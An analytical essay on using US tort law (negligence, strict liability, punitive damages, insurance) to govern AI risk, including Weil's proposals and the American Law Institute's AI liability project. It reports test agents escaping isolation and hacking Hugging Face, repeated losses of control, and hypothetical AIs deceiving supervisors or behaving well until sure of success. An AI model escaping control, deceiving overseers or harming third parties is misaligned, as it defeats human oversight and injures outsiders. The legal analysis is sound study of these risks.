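# Tort liability as a way to govern AI risk, and the American Law Institute's AI liability project

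## How US tort law applies to harm caused by AI

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Most US tort law is common law, which state judges developed case by case, and it covers harms as varied as car crashes, botched surgery and exploding boilers. A plaintiff (the person who sues) who wins usually collects money, called damages, from the defendant. Plaintiffs have recently brought a growing number of tort suits against AI companies. Some scholars think the prospect of paying damages could also lead developers to guard against catastrophes, though they disagree about how far the law would have to change. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues for much wider liability, while the scholars drafting principles on AI for the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, put more weight on the ordinary duty to take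 care.

A regulatory agency can require tests before a release, or fine a company that skipped them, whether or not anyone was hurt. A tort suit normally has to wait for an injury, and the injured person decides whether to bring it. Tort law influences conduct before an injury only indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it does to strangers has reason to count that harm among its own costs. This incentive doesn't require anyone in government to know which precaution is right.

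### What a plaintiff must prove

If a software agent wipes a hospital's patient records, the hospital's default claim against the developer is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The hospital would have to prove four things: the developer owed it a duty of care; the developer breached that duty, for example by releasing the agent without testing how it handled deletion commands; the breach caused the loss; and the hospital suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate. To prove causation, the hospital would have to show both that the records would have survived had the developer taken care and that a loss of this general kind was foreseeable, which lawyers call proximate cause.

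Under strict liability, the plaintiff need not prove a breach, and a defendant is liable even after taking every reasonable precaution. US courts reserve this rule for a few situations, chiefly abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an American Law Institute text that sets out existing common law as rules, has two conditions for such an activity. It must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved uses reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. Driving kills tens of thousands of Americans a year but fails the second condition because nearly everybody drives. The older Restatement (Second), which many state courts still follow, lists six factors, including the activity's value to the community, which could matter a good deal for AI. The law professor Ryan Calo, in Axios' *Making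 companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law.

Products liability, which makes sellers responsible for harm from defective products, falls between negligence and strict liability. A product can be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because the whole design is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. Liability for an incorrectly made unit is strict. For a design defect, courts in many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which is a lot like proving negligence.

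Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. An employer is liable for torts that an employee commits on the job, however careful the employer was, but usually not for torts the employee commits after leaving their work for personal business (a "frolic", in the old cases).

Courts award compensatory damages to make up for the harm the victim suffered. They can add punitive damages to punish or deter, but the plaintiff generally has to show something worse than carelessness, such as malice or conscious disregard of a known danger.

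### How liability enters a developer's sums

An invented example shows what difference the choice of rule makes. A developer is about to release a system with an expected harm of $40 million, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up. A $10 million precaution would cut that to $15 million. A further measure, costing $5 million, would prevent another $8 million of harm, but no court could ever observe whether the developer had taken it. (It might be the hours that engineers spend chasing odd test results which no outsider would know to ask about.)

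| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions ($m) | Remaining expected harm ($m) | Developer's total under negligence ($m) | Developer's total under strict liability ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The $10 million precaution | 10 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Both measures | 15 | 7 | 15 | 22 |

Judges often decide what care is reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it prevents. If a $10 million precaution would cut expected harm from $40 million to $15 million, a developer that skips it is negligent and could owe up to $40 million. A court that traced causes exactly might charge only the $25 million that care would have prevented, but the precaution would still cost less. A developer that takes the precaution has met its duty and owes nothing for the remaining $15 million, which the victims bear.

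Under strict liability, the developer also owes that $15 million. Adding the second measure therefore gains it $3 million, whereas under negligence it would lose $5 million. The rules produce different results only because the court cannot observe the second measure. If it could, the same cost comparison would make the measure part of reasonable care, and the developer would take the same precautions under either rule.

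For tort liability to deter developers adequately, victims must sue and win, courts must measure harm correctly, and the developer must be able to pay. The last condition fails for catastrophes. If a developer has $10 billion in assets and insurance and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, however, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and spending $50 million to eliminate the risk would cost it more than it saved. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full award judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. Its shareholders can generally lose only what they invested.

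Moving from negligence to strict liability does not solve this problem, because the same ceiling on payment applies to both. If an accident destroyed the legal system or killed everyone, no plaintiff or court would remain, so the expected payment is zero. Executives have reasons to avoid such an accident, but tort liability is not one of them. Weil's main proposal, punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse, tries to collect in advance some of the money that could not be collected after a larger accident.

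### Whether a model is a product

Courts have so far dealt with smaller-scale cases. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had been talking to the app's characters. The company argued that products liability did not apply because its app was a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. The judge ruled that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, including the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. The ruling did not extend to the ideas and words in the conversations, which courts generally do not treat as products. The judge also found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that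 risk, which was enough to allege a duty of care. The judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment.

*Garcia* is widely cited, but it is a limited precedent. The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which requires assuming that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The judge then refused to certify an early appeal, and the defendants later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning and no jury weighed the evidence. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) records the case's dismissal in January 2026, after the settlement.

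Whether AI software counts as a product under US product liability law was still in dispute in the autumn of 2026. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes, and they disagree about social media platforms. Twelve suits over psychological harm from ChatGPT are now proceeding together in San Francisco as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a judge refused in April to pause a separate federal case over a man who killed his mother and then himself, so that case is proceeding alongside the state ones.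 In the European Union, by contrast, a directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim for harm from defective commercial AI software.

A plaintiff who fails to convince a court that ChatGPT is a product can still plead negligence, which doesn't depend on that classification. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* cites a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Lawyers suing chatbot makers attack design choices in much the same way.

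### Opaque causes, criminal users and shared blame

Causation is harder to prove when nobody can explain why an AI system did what it did. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* lists this among the obstacles to treating AI as a product, along with the fact that systems change after release. Opacity also makes a design defect harder to prove, since a plaintiff who must identify a safer alternative design will struggle if no particular line of code produced the harmful output. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts do not always need to examine a system's inner workings, because a judge can infer fault from the mere fact that an autonomous car ran a red light. This seems right for red lights, but such an inference is much harder to draw from a suicide after months of conversation with an AI system, which could have several causes and does not by itself show that the system was faulty.

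AI companies can also be sued over crimes their users commit. Victims of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI, alleging in one suit that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It added in a later motion, covered in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. A third party's crime does not automatically clear a careless defendant of liability, and a landlord who leaves the locks broken, for example, may be liable for a burglary. Much depends on how broadly the court defines what OpenAI had to foresee. OpenAI could foresee that some user, among hundreds of millions, would be planning violence, even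 if it could hardly foresee this gunman.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts a similar argument from Lior, that failures of AI systems are foreseeable as a class even when the particular failure is not. But Yao argues that this shows only that somebody owed a duty, not how to split the blame. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. The man chose the goal, the agent chose the means, and a developer had built an agent that could make such a commitment without checking. Courts can already divide a loss among several careless parties, and Yao proposes that they use the interaction log to find the step at which the agent went beyond the task its user had authorized.

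Yao also borrows from vicarious liability, comparing an agent that drifts from its task to an employee on a frolic. But an AI system is not a legal person, so it commits no tort for which an employer could be liable. And because employers are not normally liable for what an employee does on a frolic, the analogy alone could leave the victim with nobody to sue, so it matters that Yao pairs it with strict products liability. In California, a statute known as AB 316 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

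### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. No customer had set the task and no other firm had deployed the agents, so the case raises little question of shared blame. The remaining question is whether existing tort law makes a developer liable when its system harms a third party during an internal test.

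Two suits address the incident directly. In one, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's unfair competition and anti-hacking laws. It seeks an injunction barring OpenAI from unauthorized access to computers, but not damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Hugging Face is not a party. LASST bases its right to sue on the staff time and money it diverted to deal with the hack. OpenAI may well contest that basis, and it calls the suit "completely without merit".

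California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed with a suit against OpenAI on November 16. He alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, an old tort that covers interference with the rights of the public at large. He wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A coalition of 15 states had earlier demanded more transparency from the company (City & State PA, 2026). Other state suits against OpenAI, including those by eight states (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*), concern harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida seeks the most far-reaching remedy. In September, its attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit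 following Hugging Face hack*).

Neither LASST nor California is asking for compensation, so a win for either would not establish what a developer owes a victim. If Hugging Face itself sued, negligence would be its most natural claim. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes allegations that could support such a claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards for the tests, missed signs over several weeks that agents had got out, and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. He calls it "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI says that he has singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That argument would be of only limited help against a negligence claim, because wide knowledge of the problem suggests that the harm was foreseeable, and US courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable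 care but not as proof of it.

The other doctrines fit less well. Products liability covers goods that a seller has put on the market, and this was an experiment inside the company. Very few firms test powerful hacking agents with the safeguards off, which favors strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. But the Restatement's rule is about physical harm, and a plaintiff would have to show that the danger persists even with reasonable care, whereas Bonta's whole case is that OpenAI did not take such care. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the opposite possibility, that care cannot eliminate the risk from such agents, in which case negligence may be the wrong framework. An intentional tort would require somebody's intent. LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual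 knowledge or "willful blindness", but there is no settled rule for how a court should treat a claim that an AI agent acted knowingly.

The need to prove damage could be the biggest obstacle to a negligence claim. Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which may include the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing passwords. Even a full award would cover only the intrusion that took place. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but any of those episodes that injured nobody would not support a negligence claim.

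## Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, now at the University of Houston, set out his proposals in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He starts from what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. A developer and its customers get most of the gains from a more capable system, while strangers bear much of the risk. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The owners would die too, but because they would weigh only their own lives rather than eight billion, they could find the gamble worth taking even if it was bad for the world.

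Weil thinks developers would not be liable for much of this risk under negligence, because courts consider only a narrow range of precautions. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth making or could have been made in a smaller car. A plaintiff hurt by an AI system would likewise have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and a court is unlikely to count not building the system as one. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so there may be no established precaution to identify. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay for the harm anyway, which gives it a reason to look for new safety methods, or to wait six months for better ones.

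Weil prefers to establish strict liability through the rule on abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He would apply the rule to systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals, not to software in general. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) similarly recommends strict liability for only some AI harms, and lighter rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

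Ryan Calo doubts that courts would do this to a socially useful technology, and Weil largely shares that forecast. He told AXRP that judges are unlikely to call any software development abnormally dangerous until someone persuades them of the risk. But usefulness seems a weak reason to refuse. Blasting is useful too, and strict liability allows it but makes the blaster pay for the damage. Calo also told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. That is probably right for precautions the industry already knows about, but Weil's complaint is about those it has yet to discover.

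Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, makes a similar case to Weil's after the Hugging Face break-in, arguing that developers cannot fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. "Ultrahazardous" is the older word for abnormally dangerous. A court, unlike a legislature, would still have to stretch a rule written for physical harm.

Weil has drawn a further argument from rogue agents. He told Bloomberg in October 2026 that an agent could do things that would be crimes for a human, "and yet no one ...". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the main federal hacking statute requires intent, and it is hard to show that anyone intended what an agent did on its own. A negligence claim also fails if the developer took reasonable care.

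Later that month, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) called for three changes to hold companies accountable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. The framework he had presented at Harvard in February 2026 combined strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

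### The punitive damages formula

Weil thinks most of the expected harm from advanced AI may come from uninsurable risks, his term for risks of harm too large for a developer and its insurers to pay for. He would make developers pay punitive damages for these risks in near misses, where a system does a small amount of damage but could easily have caused a catastrophe.

Weil's standard example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The participants fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was trustworthy, but could not have been sure that any misbehavior would be limited to something like a drug trial. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000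 of harm, and that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

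N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct. CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages and CT is the total expected compensable harm, so CP / CT splits N among the plaintiffs. EP measures how much preventing this plaintiff's injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1, and if they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of EP across all compensable harms.

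Suppose one system both mistranslates drug labels and lies to its supervisors. Improving its translation would barely reduce the chance of a catastrophe, while stopping the lying might reduce it a lot, so the formula gives most of the punitive damages to the victims of the lies. The weight is relative, so it changes how the damages are divided among cases but not their total. A developer would still owe all of N even if fixing the cause of any one of its small accidents would barely reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

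In a hypothetical example, an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million incident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million, but a firm that can pay at most $20 billion expects to pay only $200,000 for it. To recover the missing $99.8 million through an incident that has a 1% chance of happening, a court must award punitive damages of $99.8 million divided by 0.01, which is about $10 billion, or 100 times the compensation for the incident.

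The division by 1% is essential, but Weil applies it inconsistently. His formula includes it if CT is the harm one would have expected at release, here $1 million. But he also suggests that juries could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done, here $100 million, and his clinical trial figures follow that method. Under those figures, the developer pays in full only if the trial was certain to go wrong. In the invented example, the same method would produce a punitive award of $99.8 million and an expected payment of about $1 million, a hundredth of what his theory requires.

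The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed "foom liability", named after slang for an AI system that improves itself explosively. Hanson would list danger signs, such as self-improvement, and multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each one present. With a factor of two, seven signs would multiply the damages by 128. He wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that weighting the signs equally is arbitrary, and that juries would need discretion anyway because many of the signs are matters of degree. He sees the appeal of a formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate, and would be happy for a legislature to adopt a good one, but doesn't think anybody has written one yet.

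### The constitutional limit

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out punitive damages of $145 million on compensation of $1 million and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. At nine times compensation, punitive damages in the example would be $900 million after an incident. The developer's expected punitive payment would be $9 million, less than a tenth of the missing amount. The Court allowed for higher ratios where a very bad act causes little economic loss, but it also suggested lower ones where compensation is already substantial, as $100 million surely is.

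Weil answers that some precedents support high multiples, and that the awards he proposes serve an accepted purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter. He adds that a statute would warn companies in advance, which would address much of the Court's concern about fair notice.

This seems to me the weakest part of his case in law, though not in economics.

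Fair notice is only one of the Court's concerns. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff far more than it did. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and nearly all victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. A state legislature cannot overrule either decision.

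State law is another obstacle, though legislatures can remove it. Weil wants to drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, so that punitive damages would be available for ordinary negligence and even under strict liability. The law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should simply make up for the cases in which wrongdoers escape paying. Courts did not adopt their idea, and Weil said on AXRP not to expect them to adopt his. He also wants legislatures to change how the law values a death. Most states compensate relatives for their own losses but award nothing for the dead person's loss of life, so a court that applied the rule literally would value sudden human extinction at zero.

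### Disagreement over the odds

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, also raises the due process problem in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Trout adds that the change would affect all of tort law, that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of the risk would be erratic. Trout also argues that such awards would send developers a very noisy signal, so a company might decide that it was safer to invest in good lawyers than in preventing harm.

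The award depends heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. If the jury in the example put it at one in a million, the award would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. At one in 10,000, it would rise to $100 billion, which the firm could not pay. Experts disagree by at least this much. Weil suggests that evaluators examine each route to a catastrophe, estimating the chance that the system is capable of following it and the chance that a capable system would do so. Jurors would then decide what a reasonable developer should have believed at release, without the benefit of hindsight.

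Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury at least gets to see how a particular system failed. He adds that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their errors don't consistently go in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average. That is true only if the developer can pay the full award. If a firm has $20 billion, a $40 billion award against it does not make up for another jury's award of nothing, so erratic juries would weaken deterrence even if their errors balanced out.

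Trout would instead have developers pay the government an indemnity fee before each large training run. The fee would be based on the risk, and in the example would be roughly $100 million. The government would set fees by surveying experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Under certain conditions, this makes honesty a respondent's best strategy. The fees could fund safety research.

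This scheme has the advantage of not needing a near miss. But it has to price a system before anyone has seen it fail, and Weil opposes a tax on AI risk for that reason. A tax based on a model's size would charge careful and careless developers at the same rate.

### Catastrophes without warning

Trout's doubt about finding suitable near misses is harder to answer. The rarer small incidents are, the larger the punitive award for each one must be, and eventually the award exceeds what the firm can pay. In the table, only the chance of the $100 million incident differs from the example, and the firm is assumed to pay compensation before punitive damages.

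| Chance of the incident | Punitive award needed | Most the firm could pay | Expected punitive payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | $1 billion | $99.8 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $99.8 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $19.9 billion | $19.9 million |
| 0.01% | $1 trillion | $19.9 billion | $2 million |

The mechanism starts to fail once the chance of an incident drops below about 0.5%. Weil accepts the general point, but says the mechanism depends on developers expecting near misses, not on any occurring, since a developer that feared the awards enough might prevent every one. He also expects some near misses from systems that pursue narrow goals, or that try to seize resources and fail. But a capable system that behaved well until it was sure of success would produce none.

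There have been plenty of small incidents so far. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took little more than the answers to a hacking test, according to Porcaro, and California alleges more than 80 other losses of control. But these episodes involve today's agents, so they are weak evidence of how often a more capable system would fail visibly before causing serious harm.

Developers might also learn to suppress the small harms without reducing the large risk. Weil's formula partly protects against this. A developer that cut the chance of an incident from 1% to 0.5% without making a catastrophe less likely would face an award twice as large, and would save almost nothing in expected punitive damages. But if it cut the chance to 0.1%, its expected payment would fall by four-fifths, and if it eliminated such incidents it would pay nothing. Weil acknowledges this danger. Weighting awards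 towards the incidents most closely tied to the catastrophe helps only while some of those incidents still occur.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with the amount depending on how much harm a regulator thinks the system could do. A developer could not release the system unless it found affordable coverage or raised enough capital to insure itself. The requirement is partly a response to executives who don't believe in the risk, since an insurer that underestimates it loses its own money. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) contrasts this approach with proposals to let developers choose their own safety auditors.

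Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, though his paper treats harms of up to $1 trillion as insurable. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for developers that could prove they had more coverage. Even $100 billion of insurance would raise the example firm's expected payment for the catastrophe itself only from $200,000 to $1.2 million. It would help more with near misses, because the firm could then pay the necessary award for incidents whose chance of happening is as low as about one in 1,200. But some states, including California and New York, bar insurers from covering punitive damages, so the two proposals would work together there only if the legislature lifted the ban.

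Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers are most likely to reduce harm overall where companies already had too little reason to take care, particularly for catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders. Even then, insurers must be able to monitor their clients and gain from doing so. Trout favors a narrow insurance requirement for catastrophic risks, a specialized insurer covering the few large developers, and a ban on "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, concedes that some cyber insurers have supplied lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the client,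 to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. Nuclear insurers also send engineers to inspect plants. One insurer, a mutual owned by the power companies, requires its members to join an industry body that once helped force out a utility's chief executive. Serious incidents have since fallen more than tenfold. But federal regulators also supervised the plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to insurers. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although the company did not fund this research.

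Weil and Trout draw different lessons from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. Trout would make AI developers strictly liable up to a cap, arguing that a cap far above $200 billion would mostly reduce activity without increasing care (*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, 2024). Weil rejects a cap. He argues that regulators knew how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Mark Geistfeld, a scholar working on the American Law Institute's project, is concerned that strict liability could raise insurance costs for the people it is meant to protect (*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, 2026).

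### What Weil leaves to other policies

Weil calls liability the centerpiece of AI governance, but not the whole of it. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) notes that liability does little to fund safety research, which competitors can copy without paying. He recommends prizes and subsidies for this. Liability also cannot cover harms with very indirect causes. If one developer publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the market leader then rushes out a dangerous system, no court would hold the first developer liable. Election interference is unlikely to give anyone a legal claim.

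Strict rules in one country could drive development to another, and a plaintiff who won in court might then be unable to collect damages. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that the United States and China would sign one. Governments are usually immune from suit, and officials respond more to politics than to damages, so liability would lose most of its deterrent effect if a government nationalized the leading developers.

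## The case for negligence, and what the American Law Institute may recommend

Weil's proposals would take effect only if a legislature or court adopted them. Judges facing a new kind of case often consult the American Law Institute's texts. The Institute's governing Council approved a project on AI liability in October 2024. The project's reporters, who write the drafts, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale. Both have published arguments against the kind of broad strict liability that Weil wants.

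The American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page lists a large group of advisers and other participants, including federal and state judges, tort scholars, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Ryan Calo, who doubts that courts will call AI abnormally dangerous, is on the list, but Weil is not.

A Restatement needs a body of decisions to restate, and Geistfeld said at the launch that none yet existed for AI. The Institute therefore chose to write Principles, which recommend rules. According to the Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it addresses Principles mainly to legislatures, agencies and private organizations, but also to courts when an area is too new to have much settled law. In an interview summarized in Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability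 Comes Into Focus* (2026), Geistfeld said the project's question is "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require".

The reporters first discuss a preliminary draft with their advisers and a group of interested members. They take a revised version to the Council, which sends what it accepts to the members for a vote at the annual meeting. A text becomes the American Law Institute's position only when both the Council and the members have approved it. The AI project still seems to have been at the preliminary stage in the summer of 2026, since the Institute's notice for *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists an online meeting of advisers and members for June 26.

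Only members and participants can read the drafts, so the public does not know whether the drafts favor negligence. Public accounts list questions the project is considering, such as whether an AI system is a product and how to divide liability between a developer and the firms that deploy its model, but do not give the answers. The reporters' articles offer some clues, but do not represent the Institute's position.

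### Which catastrophes the project covers

The project deals with bodily injury and property damage. That would include a pandemic started with an AI-designed virus, an attack on a power grid that killed hospital patients, and suicides after conversations with a chatbot. The project may leave out purely financial losses, such as those from a cyberattack that emptied bank accounts or closed a stock exchange, even though these could reach billions of dollars. Erased data is a borderline case, because courts disagree about whether it counts as property damage. The Institute has said it will consider later whether to take a broader approach.

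Hugging Face's costs after the break-in are probably outside the project too. Ramakrishnan goes further in his own paper, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He imagines a model that keeps entering a company's database. The model damages nothing, but the company has to spend heavily on investigation and protection. He writes that tort law currently gives the company no remedy, and suggests that courts could borrow from the federal hacking statute to create a duty for developers to take care not to release such a model.

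He proposes similar duties for models that commit fraud or inflict severe emotional distress. His best precedent is a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who defrauded them, even though their loss was purely financial. He argues that a developer is even more closely connected to the wrong than an employer is, because it made the agent.

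### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Negligence covers risks that more specialized rules miss. For example, if an insider steals a badly guarded model and uses it to kill people, products liability does not apply because the developer never sold or distributed anything, but the duty to take reasonable care still applies.

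His main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause while receiving only part of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would require the developer to compensate the victim, while a negligence rule would require this only if releasing the model in that form had been unreasonable.

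Weil proposes making developers pay for the harm and subsidizing the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decisions that matter. However large its annual grant, a developer would still save money by having its model refuse questions about safe doses of a common medicine. The government would have to subsidize particular answers, which no agency could realistically do. This reply is good when the same ability produces both the benefit and the harm. It is much weaker for an agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative, since customers gain little from that behavior.

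Ramakrishnan also opposes a narrower rule that would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities. Courts have usually applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and have refused to extend it to gun sales. That distinction would not protect a developer whose internal test went wrong, because the developer would be the user. It will also become harder to call the activity uncommon as more developers build models with the same capabilities. And he doubts that courts could decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid unaided may count, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would.

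Weil argues that existing negligence law cannot cover failures that nobody knows how to prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behavior impossible to predict or prevent. The developers he examined all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

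Weil's claim is therefore too strong as a statement of law. But the suits so far mostly concern chatbots and individual users, and in those cases plaintiffs can point to a safeguard the company might have added. A court that would hold a developer liable for a plainly reckless release might still be unwilling to decide that a developer should have waited another six months. The Restatement also lets judges rule that there is no duty when the plaintiff objects to a company having made a product at all.

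Weil says it will be hard to prove causation, which requires showing that a skipped test would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. A jury could draw the same inference about a developer that skipped tests for hacking and then released a model that hacked.

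### When the harm is more than the developer can pay

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also works better than strict liability when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. Strict liability takes everything the company has even if it was careful, while negligence gives a careful company a chance of keeping its assets. The company's lawyers can therefore tell executives that following the best safety practices offers some protection against bankruptcy.

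In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the developer's total cost under each regime, which is the cost of precautions plus the damages it expects to pay.

| Safety regime | Cost ($m) | Chance of catastrophe | Total under strict liability ($m) | Total under negligence if courts require the advanced regime ($m) | Total under negligence if courts require the comprehensive regime ($m) |
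|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 |

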